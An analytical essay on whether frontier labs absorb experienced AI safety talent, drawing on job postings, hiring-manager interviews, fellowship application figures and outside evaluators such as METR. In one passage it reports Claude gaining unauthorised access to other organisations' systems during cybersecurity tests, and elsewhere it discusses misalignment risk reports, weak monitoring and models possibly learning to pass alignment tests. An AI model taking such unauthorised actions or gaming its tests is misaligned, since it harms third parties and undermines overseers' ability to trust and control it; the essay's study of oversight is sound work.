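The 80,000 Hours board shows only the lab jobs that its staff picked. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers every job on the careers pages of labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. It focuses mainly on the companies' business plans.

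Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the previous year it had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open jobs and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI had 21 jobs in chip design, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listings, so it must have had roughly 700 open jobs in all, about 50 of them in research. Most of these were presumably not in safety, so OpenAI may well have had fewer vacancies for safety researchers than Goodfire had vacancies of all kinds in June, which was 24.

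A smaller count found something similar. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used an AI coding tool to sort the openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic had the most safety openings, including machine-learning engineering jobs on its Safeguards team and three jobs in interpretability. OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven research postings, none of them for its alignment team.

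The article suggests that OpenAI's number might be low because its research teams are full, because they are hiring privately, or because the company has moved on from research to products. It leans towards the last reason because OpenAI had 31 openings for product engineers. But a company can expand its product teams and still hire researchers privately, so those openings don't rule out private hiring. If Olson's count of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI is even roughly right, a tally of advertisements from that period would miss nearly all of their successors.

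### From advertisements to hires

Testing the flow reading of the claim requires knowing how many hires each advertisement produced, which nobody outside the employers can work out. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. The analyst of the 3,654 postings thought it unlikely that such differences would affect the results much. That is reasonable for a study of which skills employers want, but not for a comparison of how many people they hire.

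Labs had 111 of the research-engineering postings and everyone else had 251, so for labs to make most of the hires, each lab posting would have to produce about 2.3 times as many hires as each posting elsewhere. A fast-growing company could easily hire several people through one general advertisement kept open all year, while a nonprofit with 35 staff is more likely to be filling a single post. But even small employers sometimes use one advertisement to hire more than one person. *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, a 2026 recruitment post by De Santis, lists one job with "up to 2 hires".

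Some lab advertisements are for jobs that aren't currently open. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* is only an invitation to express interest, with a note that the team has no such position open. Anthropic had also already filled its 2025 places on the Alignment Finetuning team but left the form up for future applicants. The analyst didn't remove advertisements like these, so the 3,654 postings may include a few.

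Research on the wider American labour market doesn't show whether frontier labs or nonprofits make more hires per advertisement. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger's *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2013) uses a large government survey of employers to estimate how quickly they fill vacancies. Vacancies fill much faster at fast-growing employers and more slowly at large ones. Frontier labs are growing fast but are much larger than the nonprofits, so the two effects act in opposite directions. *Ghost Jobs* (2023), by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, estimates that American employers made fewer than 0.5 hires per posting in 2023, down from 0.75 in 2018. If that holds in AI safety, total hires are well below the number of advertisements.

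Hiring without an advertisement is the larger gap. An earlier version of the American study, *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), found that more than one in six hires were made without a recorded vacancy. The proportion is probably higher for senior safety staff, who often know one another, and labs can also fill jobs by internal transfer. If every research-engineering posting led to one hire, and labs made one unadvertised hire for each advertised one, they would account for only 222 of 473 hires, or 47%, even if no outside employer hired without advertising.

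But outside employers also recruit privately. According to De Santis, the headhunting team at 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter of 2026. Some of those jobs may also have been advertised publicly, and the service has placed only a little over 40 people since 2025. Still, the searches show that many organisations don't rely on advertisements alone. Labs would have to hire privately much more than everyone else does for private hiring to give them a majority of the flow.

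Advertisements also don't show who was hired. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience. The figure covers the whole company, and its safety teams may differ. If they are similar, a lab filling ten advertised safety jobs could hire only five people with any machine-learning background, and perhaps fewer with five years of it.

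## What hiring managers say they lack

Hiring managers know which jobs they couldn't fill and what the unsuccessful candidates lacked, which job advertisements don't show. Since 2024, two organisations that train people for AI safety have interviewed dozens of hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees mainly complained that they lack people who can lead technical work without much supervision. Labs want these people too, so competition from labs probably isn't the only reason nonprofits can't find them.

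### Too few people who can supervise

The fullest recent account is John Teichman's report for MATS Research, based on 23 interviews he conducted in late 2025. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and included labs, nonprofits, safety companies, government bodies, think tanks and funders. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so readers can't tell how many interviewees agreed with a given point. MATS also trains fellows whom such employers hire, which gives it good access but may tilt the sample towards organisations it already knows.

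Teichman traces the shortage to a lack of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation with few seniors can't absorb many juniors, even if it has the money to pay them. It therefore looks for people who can contribute straight away with little supervision, and most of them are senior researchers, who are already scarce.

A hypothetical nonprofit has four senior researchers, each supervising three juniors. If one senior leaves for a lab and the other three can't take on more juniors, the nonprofit loses room for four of its 16 research staff. A few moves to labs could therefore cause a shortage outside them that is larger than the number of people who moved. But the field as a whole might lose nothing if the researcher supervises three people at the lab.

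Because they lack supervisors, employers also can't risk a bad hire, so they rely mostly on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. MATS Research found that this counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. An engineer who has spent ten years at a search company probably has no such reference. Fellowships help because they let employers watch someone work for a few months, but some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

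This suggests a third explanation for the shortage, besides the labs having hired the experienced people and those people not being interested. Some may have applied and been rejected because nobody in the field could vouch for them. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because MATS spoke to employers and funders, not to rejected applicants.

Interviewees expected seniority to matter even more as AI tools improve. They said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and leave code that someone has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. When a reader asked how well the predictions in an earlier MATS report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked them but that they seemed right in direction.

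### How much the other sources add

For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations in technical research, policy and communications. The managers said they wanted people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. Few candidates have five years of direct experience in AI safety, so employers will accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere.

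BlueDot's example of a suitable engineer has shipped high-quality code somewhere demanding, such as a big technology company. They can make good design decisions about machine-learning pipelines and large codebases, and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. The profile is a composite, so no single employer necessarily asked for all of it. The same engineer would be an excellent candidate for a lab's safeguards team, so it is plausible that labs and nonprofits are competing for the same people.

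BlueDot's account partly conflicts with the MATS finding about references. An employer may sincerely say it welcomes people from ordinary industry, then pick the candidate a friend recommends. BlueDot thinks the biggest barrier for capable newcomers is a lack of context about AI safety, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. BlueDot could be right, but as a course provider it has an obvious interest in that diagnosis.

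The 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion, based on the posts and documents its author could find from about three years. The field has strong programmes for producing young researchers, but too few senior people to mentor them. Research managers are especially hard to find. The review notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so the field could perhaps recruit some from people who have led technical teams elsewhere.

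This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the review is not an independent third confirmation. Its section on technical research cites both Teichman's interviews and BlueDot's. The review also warns that most of its content relies heavily on MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd.

The review also says that the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to reducing the risks of AI. The author was writing about senior operations jobs, such as head of operations, and called the evidence anecdotal, but later says that the trade-off between experience and commitment seems to exist for most types of job. If that includes machine-learning engineers, committed seniors are rare on the market, possibly because labs already employ them or because there were never many.

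### Whether labs report the same shortage

If labs could easily find experienced people, their hiring would be a very good explanation for the nonprofits' trouble finding them. Most of these sources don't report the labs' needs separately, so they can't show whether this is the case.

BlueDot describes the employers it interviewed as having fewer than 50 staff, which rules out the frontier labs. The 2026 review mostly discusses the field as a whole. MATS Research interviewed people at labs and describes lab jobs separately, but its account of the supervisor shortage covers technical organisations in general. It is therefore unclear how much the interviewees at labs complained about the shortage.

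In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum username) held an earlier round of 31 anonymous MATS interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others, and sorted the answers by type of employer. Interviewees at labs were most excited about hiring experienced researchers with a strong machine-learning background who could run experiments quickly. The labs' safety teams had a large backlog of experiments, and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments.

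Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted people who could run experiments, but didn't necessarily need them to have much experience. Those with 10 to 30 staff prioritised people who could manage projects and other researchers. So in 2024, the labs were at least as keen on experienced machine-learning researchers as the small nonprofits were.

Labs had trouble finding managers as well. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire and said the role had been hard to fill. The team wanted someone with research or engineering experience who was good at managing people and enthusiastic about its mission, which is much the same person a growing nonprofit would want.

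More recently, Teichman wrote that labs still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but expected AI to take over much of that work within a few years. Labs were increasingly looking for people who could also come up with new research agendas, or who at least had exceptional "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions without constant guidance. MATS found research taste one of the hardest skills to train.

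These sources show that labs want more experienced people than they have, so the labs are unlikely to have a surplus. They don't establish that labs find hiring as hard as nonprofits do, and none of them reports how many lab vacancies stayed empty or how long vacancies took to fill.

Suppose 50 people can lead this kind of work, labs want 60 and outside organisations want 30. If 35 work at labs and 15 work elsewhere, the labs are short of 25 and the outside organisations are short of 15. Moving ten people out of the labs would cut the outside shortage to five and raise the labs' shortage to 35, leaving the total at 40. Competition from labs makes the outside shortage worse in this example, but the field also needs more people who can do the work.

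### Engineers who never apply

Most engineers who transfer to implementation jobs within a lab never apply to nonprofits. Labs have good reasons to fill these jobs internally, because existing staff already know the company's systems. In 2024, yams and colleagues heard that many developers would risk "drowning" in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Outsiders can't easily prepare for this, because nobody outside a frontier lab has such a codebase to practise on. The MATS interviewees suggested giving fellows access to large shared codebases, which would help with general skills but not with a particular company's code.

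An engineer who has spent eight years on Google's search engine might hear from a colleague that a safety team needs someone who can run large models cheaply. The engineer could join the team without applying to a safety organisation or doing a fellowship, and might keep the same job title.

Transfers could therefore add many people to lab safety teams without anyone outside noticing. By Olson's count, about 10,600 people at four labs did work other than safety in early 2026. If 1% of them had moved to safety, those teams would have gained about 106 people, three times as many as METR employed that summer. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because many of the 10,600 couldn't do safety work and MATS Research gives no number for transfers.

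The route also gives labs an advantage that has little to do with how they recruit for safety. Any good engineer a lab hires to work on its products could later move to safety work. A nonprofit with 35 staff has no such reserve, so to hire the same engineer it would have to reach them before the lab did or persuade them to leave.

Research jobs are more open to outsiders than implementation jobs. Teichman reports that labs will consider fellows with particular expertise, such as evaluating language models, or with a strong commitment to the mission. So someone who wants to do safety research can apply directly, while someone who wants to do implementation may do better to join the lab as an ordinary engineer first.

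### Does a lab hire relieve the shortage?

If most experienced people do go to labs, they may be doing the work that matters most there. A nonprofit's unfilled post would then be bad for the nonprofit but not necessarily for AI safety.

The best argument for this view is that some of the work can only be done at the labs that build the models. MATS Research says that implementation "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". A nonprofit can invent a way to make models more honest, but only the lab can find out whether the method makes its main product worse at coding, and then add it to that product.

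Access to records matters too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outside organisation could have done without its help. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged and found nothing else as serious.

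Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, makes a strong reply in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Many of Benton's former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. They feel that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and that if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. On this view, a lab can hire excellent safety researchers and still move too fast for their work to be enough.

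Benton's argument shows that more safety staff won't necessarily make a lab safe. The researchers' work can still be useful, since a classifier that blocks help with a biological weapon is valuable even at a company that is moving too fast.

Benton also gives reasons to work outside the labs. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and Benton doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while nobody else can see what is happening inside them. Independent evaluators could change that. Lab employees can't do this job, however skilled they are, because they work for the company being examined.

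Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. They also need to be independent, so they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

#### METR's review of Anthropic

A METR review from October 2026 shows what independent evaluators can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It defends eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

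In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. These examples made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

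This distinction matters. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the next model may not be safe. Someone inside Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion, and perhaps did, but an outsider was in a better position to publish it.

Jurkovic and colleagues, the outside reviewers, also depended on Anthropic. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

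METR had more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

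Those conclusions sometimes differed from the company's. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

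#### Objections to relying on outsiders

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says that METR has too few staff, that it isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

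The complaint about authority is hard to answer because METR can't force Anthropic to do anything. A law might change that, but more experienced staff wouldn't. The complaint about staffing, however, supports the case for hiring more people outside the labs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team inside Anthropic at six. Placing six at each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take 24 people, more than two-thirds of the 35 staff METR had in the summer.

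Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside groups could usefully check companies' safety claims, but that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Auditors can't verify claims that nobody knows how to test, so there is less reason to hire large numbers of them right away. The case for hiring experienced researchers outside the labs still holds, because someone has to develop the methods. Cotra also argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement, which is a problem if most of the relevant evidence stays inside the companies.

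Outside scrutiny has already helped in ways that don't depend on better methods. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The company came across the transcripts containing a fourth only in August, while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic might have missed it for longer if nobody outside had been due to look at the records.

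Outside evaluators can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A safety researcher at one of these companies would be very unlikely to get the same access to the other three.

A lab hire relieves the shortage for only some kinds of work. An experienced engineer who makes Claude's safeguards cheaper to run does work that METR can't, and the field may be better off than if METR had hired that person. But Anthropic could double its safety teams and still need someone else to review its risk reports. An experienced person at a lab can't replace an outside reviewer, and may not be able to become one easily. A researcher who leaves Anthropic with shares in the company would have to give them up to meet Anthropic's own standard for an independent evaluator.

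## What application figures leave out

Few organisations publish application figures, and the published figures almost never record how much experience the applicants had. They therefore rarely show how many experienced people applied and failed, which employers' testimony can't show either. Even complete figures would leave out anyone who went straight to a lab.

### What the published figures record

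The most detailed figures come from the MATS fellowship. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants from first form to final offer. They described their work experience when they applied, but the analysis groups them only by research track. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* adds education and whether applicants were still students. Neither analysis gives years of work experience. MATS's advice to applicants says its fellows range from undergraduates to senior researchers and technical leads, but doesn't give the number of each.

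The clearest application figures for a lab programme come from a university news page. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) gives the numbers of places and applicants for the second cohort of Anthropic's safety fellowship. Anthropic's latest call for applications gives the number of fellows since early 2025, which is more than 200, but not the number of applicants. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning work, so the applicants are probably a mixed group. Neither page covers permanent jobs on lab safety teams, and figures for those jobs would be much more useful for testing the claim.

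Other fellowships mostly give only an acceptance rate. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts SPAR, a part-time online programme, at about 20% for people who apply to three to five of its projects, and estimates 3–10% for full-time paid fellowships. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the organisers of one fellowship estimate their own rate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many research fellowships below 3%, but relies on its author's unpublished research. None of these rates is broken down by experience.

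Figures for actual jobs are rarer still. Kidd, who runs MATS, has given a hire rate for its operations jobs, which don't require machine-learning skills. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, a job advertisement from a think tank on AI governance, mentions finding the best 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, but it doesn't name a hiring round, so the number may be only an example. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, had received "dozens of applications" for the adviser post but had appointed no one by May 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the post was still empty that autumn.

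One employer did record applicants' experience, though not for an AI safety job. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* analyses a hiring round at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that hired a few software engineers. Of its 85 applicants, 17 had held a job with "senior" in the title and seven had worked at one of the biggest technology companies. The typical applicant to this nonprofit was well past the junior stage, though their experience was not necessarily in machine learning.

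| Programme or job | Applications | Outcome | Applicants' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers (5.7%) | Education and student status only |
| Anthropic fellowship, second cohort | 2,000 | 32 places (1.6%) | Not given |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | Not given | About 20% accepted | Not given |
| MATS operations jobs | Not given | About 2% hired | Not given |
| EU AI Office, lead scientific adviser | "Dozens" | Post empty in autumn 2025 | Not given |
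| Centre for Effective Altruism, software engineers | 85 | About 3.5% hired | Average of 9.4 years |

A low acceptance rate does not prove that plenty of capable people apply, because low rates are normal in technology hiring. Gem (2026), which sells recruiting software, reports that employers hire about one in 500 applicants (0.2%) for engineering jobs and one in 1,000 (0.1%) for data science. Even Anthropic's 1.6% is high by that standard, though a fellowship of a few months is not the same as a permanent job.

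The rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. MATS made offers to 5.7% of everyone who applied but to 16% of those who reached its final stage. Adding up applicants over several rounds counts some people more than once. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. METR's figures would also be hard to compare over time, because its advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* merges the applications for several earlier research jobs, and earlier applicants needn't apply again.

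Some programmes reject nearly all applicants and still have unfilled places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have capacity for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for policy work. A shortage of places therefore can't fully explain the low acceptance rates. Either most applicants fall short of the standard, or the programmes are bad at identifying who would do well.

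The two largest fellowship figures are weak evidence that labs attract more interest, though mainly among newcomers. Anthropic's programme had 2,000 applicants for 32 places, while MATS, with around 120 places per cohort, had 1,454 and 1,296 completed applications for its two cohorts before summer 2026. Anthropic's programme therefore drew more applicants than either MATS cohort, for about a quarter of the places. Many people presumably applied to both.

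### Why a small share can hide many people

Probably the most important mistake people make with application figures is confusing the share of applicants who are experienced with the share of experienced people who apply. The number of junior applicants heavily affects the first share but has no effect on the second. A nonprofit that finds 3% of its applicants are experienced therefore can't conclude from this that hardly any experienced people want to do safety work.

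A formula makes the difference clear:

experienced share = N_e·a_e / (N_e·a_e + N_j·a_j)

The share of applicants who are experienced depends on how many experienced and junior people are interested in safety work and what fraction of each group applies. A small share may mean that many experienced people are interested, including those already on lab safety teams, but few apply because labs have hired most of them. It may also mean that few experienced people are interested in safety work.

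If a hypothetical nonprofit has 3,000 junior applicants and 100 experienced ones, 3.2% of its applicants are experienced. That figure would be the same whether only 100 experienced people were interested and all of them applied, or 1,000 were interested and a tenth of them applied. The remedies would be different, though. In the first case, the nonprofit has already reached every interested experienced person, and the field needs to interest or train more people. In the second, 900 interested people are somewhere else, and it would be worth finding out where.

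Counting applications instead of people makes the share from experienced practitioners even smaller. Suppose the 3,000 juniors send 15 applications each, while the 100 experienced people send two each. Juniors then send 45,000 applications and experienced people send 200, or about 0.4% of the total. If the applications are spread evenly over 30 employers, each gets 1,500 from juniors and about seven from experienced people. All 30 hiring managers could truthfully report that experienced applicants are extremely rare, even though 100 are looking for work.

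The figures of 15 applications and two are invented, but a gap in that direction is likely. A recent graduate may need to apply many times to get a first job. Someone with ten years' experience and a good job can wait for the right opening, and may need only one application if a former colleague works there.

Experienced people's share of applications can also fall when their number stays the same. MATS had 1,296 completed applications for one cohort and 2,210 for the next, for which it deliberately recruited a very large first-stage pool. If exactly 100 in each group came from experienced people (again an invented number), their share would have dropped from 7.7% to 4.5%. An employer that advertises more widely to students will see the same effect, and may mistake it for a loss of senior applicants.

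An employer should therefore look at the number of experienced applicants before looking at their share. But even if 100 experienced people apply, the employer knows only that N_e is at least 100 and can't tell how much larger it might be.

### People who never enter the count

Application figures leave out some of the people an employer hires or would like to hire. Most ways of being hired without applying favour experienced candidates, because they depend on a reputation or network that juniors haven't had time to build.

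Referrals are the most familiar route that application figures can miss. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered a $21,000 bonus for referring someone through a separate form. A referred candidate might also fill in an ordinary application later, so whether they are counted depends on how METR keeps its records. The size of the bonus suggests that METR didn't expect the advertisement alone to bring in enough suitable people.

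Recruiters also approach people who haven't applied. Gem, which sells recruiting tools, found that in engineering and data science, candidates whom a recruiter had sought out were eight times as likely to be hired as people who applied on their own. The figure covers technology companies in general, and Gem has a commercial interest in it, but a large difference is plausible because recruiters contact only people who already look suitable. 80,000 Hours runs headhunting searches for safety organisations in the same way. Application counts therefore miss some of the strongest candidates.

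Public employers usually have to advertise jobs, but there are exceptions. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Commission let the institute appoint a small number of specialists without open competition, provided that they passed technical and behavioural interviews. It later expanded the scheme. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at senior grades, so some of these appointments are public, but none of them appear in counts of people who answered an advertisement.

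Fellowships also have routes in besides their main selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 applicants in the main MATS process who had also been trained by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who selects fellows separately. Fourteen of the 23 failed the main process's scoring stage, yet mentors later ranked eight of those 14 as candidates they might take. The application total includes such people, but anyone who inferred from the funnel how MATS chooses its fellows would be wrong about them.

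Senior researchers also increasingly have their own programmes. Besides the Anthropic Residency, cleverhack lists a MATS Residency that takes up to 30 researchers a year, for six to 24 months, at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. An experienced researcher who might once have applied for the ordinary fellowship can now apply to one of these instead. If many do, the fellowship's applicants will look more junior even if senior interest is growing.

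Internal transfers at labs never produce an application to an outside organisation, so they are missing from these figures altogether.

Of the candidates an employer loses, those who withdraw after getting a lab offer bear most directly on the claim. The published figures usually count them as applicants but don't show why they left. At the Centre for Effective Altruism, 45 people passed the screening interview, but only 35 took part in the trial task that followed. Some had withdrawn, and the analysis doesn't give their reasons. They might have had better offers or not wanted to do the task.

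Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that potential recruits to the EU AI Office had taken other jobs during a hiring process that lasts several months. Uuk didn't say how many, or whether the other jobs were at labs. At least two people left the office for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, so it was losing staff to another public employer as well as competing with rich companies. An employer that hires slowly will lose candidates to whoever makes the first offer, which may not be a lab.

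### Other explanations for the same figures

Competition from labs would lower the number of experienced applicants elsewhere. So would several other things, and application figures alone can't tell them apart.

Experienced people may not be interested in safety work. They may doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, or enjoy the work they already do. The headcounts make this plausible, since even inside the labs most experienced practitioners probably work on something other than safety.

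Some experienced engineers may agree that the problem matters but not know that anyone outside the labs would pay them to work on it, because they have never read a safety forum or looked at a specialist job board. If this is common, advertising in ordinary engineering channels should quickly raise the number of experienced applicants. Labs have an advantage here because nearly every machine-learning engineer has heard of them.

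Others know about the opportunities but sensibly decide not to apply. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argues that people with a busy schedule or a well-paid alternative should want a better chance of success before they apply. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors. yeedrag got as far as a work test, so most applicants probably spend less. But an engineer who values their time at $200 an hour would give up $4,400 worth of it on a similar unsuccessful application.

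Career advice can also keep experienced researchers out of fellowship application figures. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the top fellowships or straight to full-time jobs. If they follow this advice, very few of them will apply to the less selective fellowships, however many want to work in safety.

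#### Rejection at screening

Another possibility is that experienced people apply and are rejected. Rejection alone can't explain a low share of experienced people among all applicants, since rejected applicants still count. But hiring managers often meet only the candidates who pass the first stages, and may describe those as "the applicants". Rejection can also reduce later applications if experienced people don't apply again.

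MATS's scoring method shows how this could happen unintentionally. For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model graded applicants' materials. On the largest track, which covers experimental work, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then adjusted the research score for relevance, so applicants whose experience closely matched the projects they wanted kept all of it, while those with distant experience kept 60%.

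If two applicants had equal marks on all three parts, the one with distant experience would end up with a total score 20% lower. Applicants on this track who reached the final stage had an average score of 2.46, and most of those rejected at this point were in a group that averaged 1.78. A 20% reduction would take someone from 2.46 to 1.97, most of the way to the lower group's average. A researcher with a long career outside safety could easily be in this position. The adjustment is reasonable for a programme that lasts only a few months, because someone with relevant experience can start sooner, but it would still tend to exclude some of the people that those in the field say they want to attract from industry.

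It is harder to tell whether the screening rejects people who would have done well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Information from the applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. These figures are low, but each is based on only 55 to 67 fellows, all of whom had already passed the screening. Applications could be a poor guide to which of two strong candidates is better but still a good guide to who is clearly unsuitable, which is roughly what MATS concludes.

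A small test within the 2026 round points the other way. MATS advanced 14 people to the final stage despite low overall scores because they had done very well on a standard coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally, so the scoring had missed some candidates mentors wanted. But MATS (2026) found that, across several cohorts, the coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors later rated them, so the five may have been attractive candidates without being unusually good researchers.

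The Centre for Effective Altruism's round is the only one of these that tests experience directly, and experience hardly mattered. Each additional year raised the odds of passing the first sift by about 1%, with a margin of error from a 5% fall to an 8% rise. Candidates with long careers and famous former employers often failed, while some with very little experience passed. One reader rightly objected that seven people from big technology companies were far too few for a statistical model. The figures show that an employer can have plenty of experienced applicants and still reject most of them, but they can't show that experience is useless.

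Kidd gives some support to the same idea for research posts. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience of safety research. MATS now accepts a much smaller share, so it presumably rejects even more such people, unless the quality of the pool has fallen. Kidd gives no count either, and "very proficient" needn't mean five years of professional work.

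There is more direct evidence for rejection at screening than for lack of interest or awareness, mainly because employers can observe it. This doesn't show that rejection matters most, because the people who never apply could easily outnumber those who apply and fail, and application records would look the same either way.

### The data an employer would need

An employer that wants to know why it has so few experienced applicants could start with its own records. It would need to record how many years each applicant had worked in machine learning and apply the same cut-off for "experienced" to everyone. It would also need to record whether each person came through an advertisement, a referral or a recruiter, and at what stage they left the process. Those who withdrew would need to be asked where they were going. After a year, the employer could count how many experienced applicants it had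 rejected and how many it had lost to labs.

These records would still leave out people who never applied. To learn about them, the employer would have to survey a random sample of experienced practitioners, drawn from a source such as conference author lists or professional profiles. The employer would ask them whether they would consider safety work, whether they had heard of the employer, whether they had applied and where they worked now.

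The survey would supply the missing number in the formula. Suppose 200 of the people surveyed are interested in safety work and 20 of them applied. Then a_e is 10%, and if the employer had 100 experienced applicants, there are about 1,000 interested people. If 180 of the 200 had applied, there would be only about 111 interested people. The employer could also look at where the 180 non-applicants in the first case work. If 120 were on lab safety teams, competition from labs would be a very good explanation. If only ten were, the employer would need another explanation. People who don't care about AI safety are less likely to answer such a survey, so the employer would have to follow up with people who don't reply to avoid overstating interest.

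| Explanation | What the employer would find |
|---|---|
| Labs have hired them | Many interested non-applicants work on lab safety teams, or withdrew to join one |
| They aren't interested | Most decline even after hearing about the work and the pay |
| They are unaware | Many apply once someone tells them about the job |
| Applying costs too much | More apply when the process is shorter |
| Screening rejects them | They are common among applicants and rare at interview, and do well when tested anyway |

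More than one of these could be true, and some would be hard to separate even with good data. A researcher might have joined a lab because a nonprofit rejected them two years earlier. The survey would count this person as a lab hire, although the nonprofit could have hired them first.

Employers probably already hold much of the information about their applicants. AISI's privacy notice for applicants lists CVs and occupations among the data it processes, and planning as one reason for gathering hiring statistics. MATS has applicants' descriptions of their own experience. Kidd has said that publishing application statistics is an appealing idea, as a way to make rejected applicants feel better. Including the share of applicants who are experienced, with a clear cut-off for what counts as experienced, would take little extra work.

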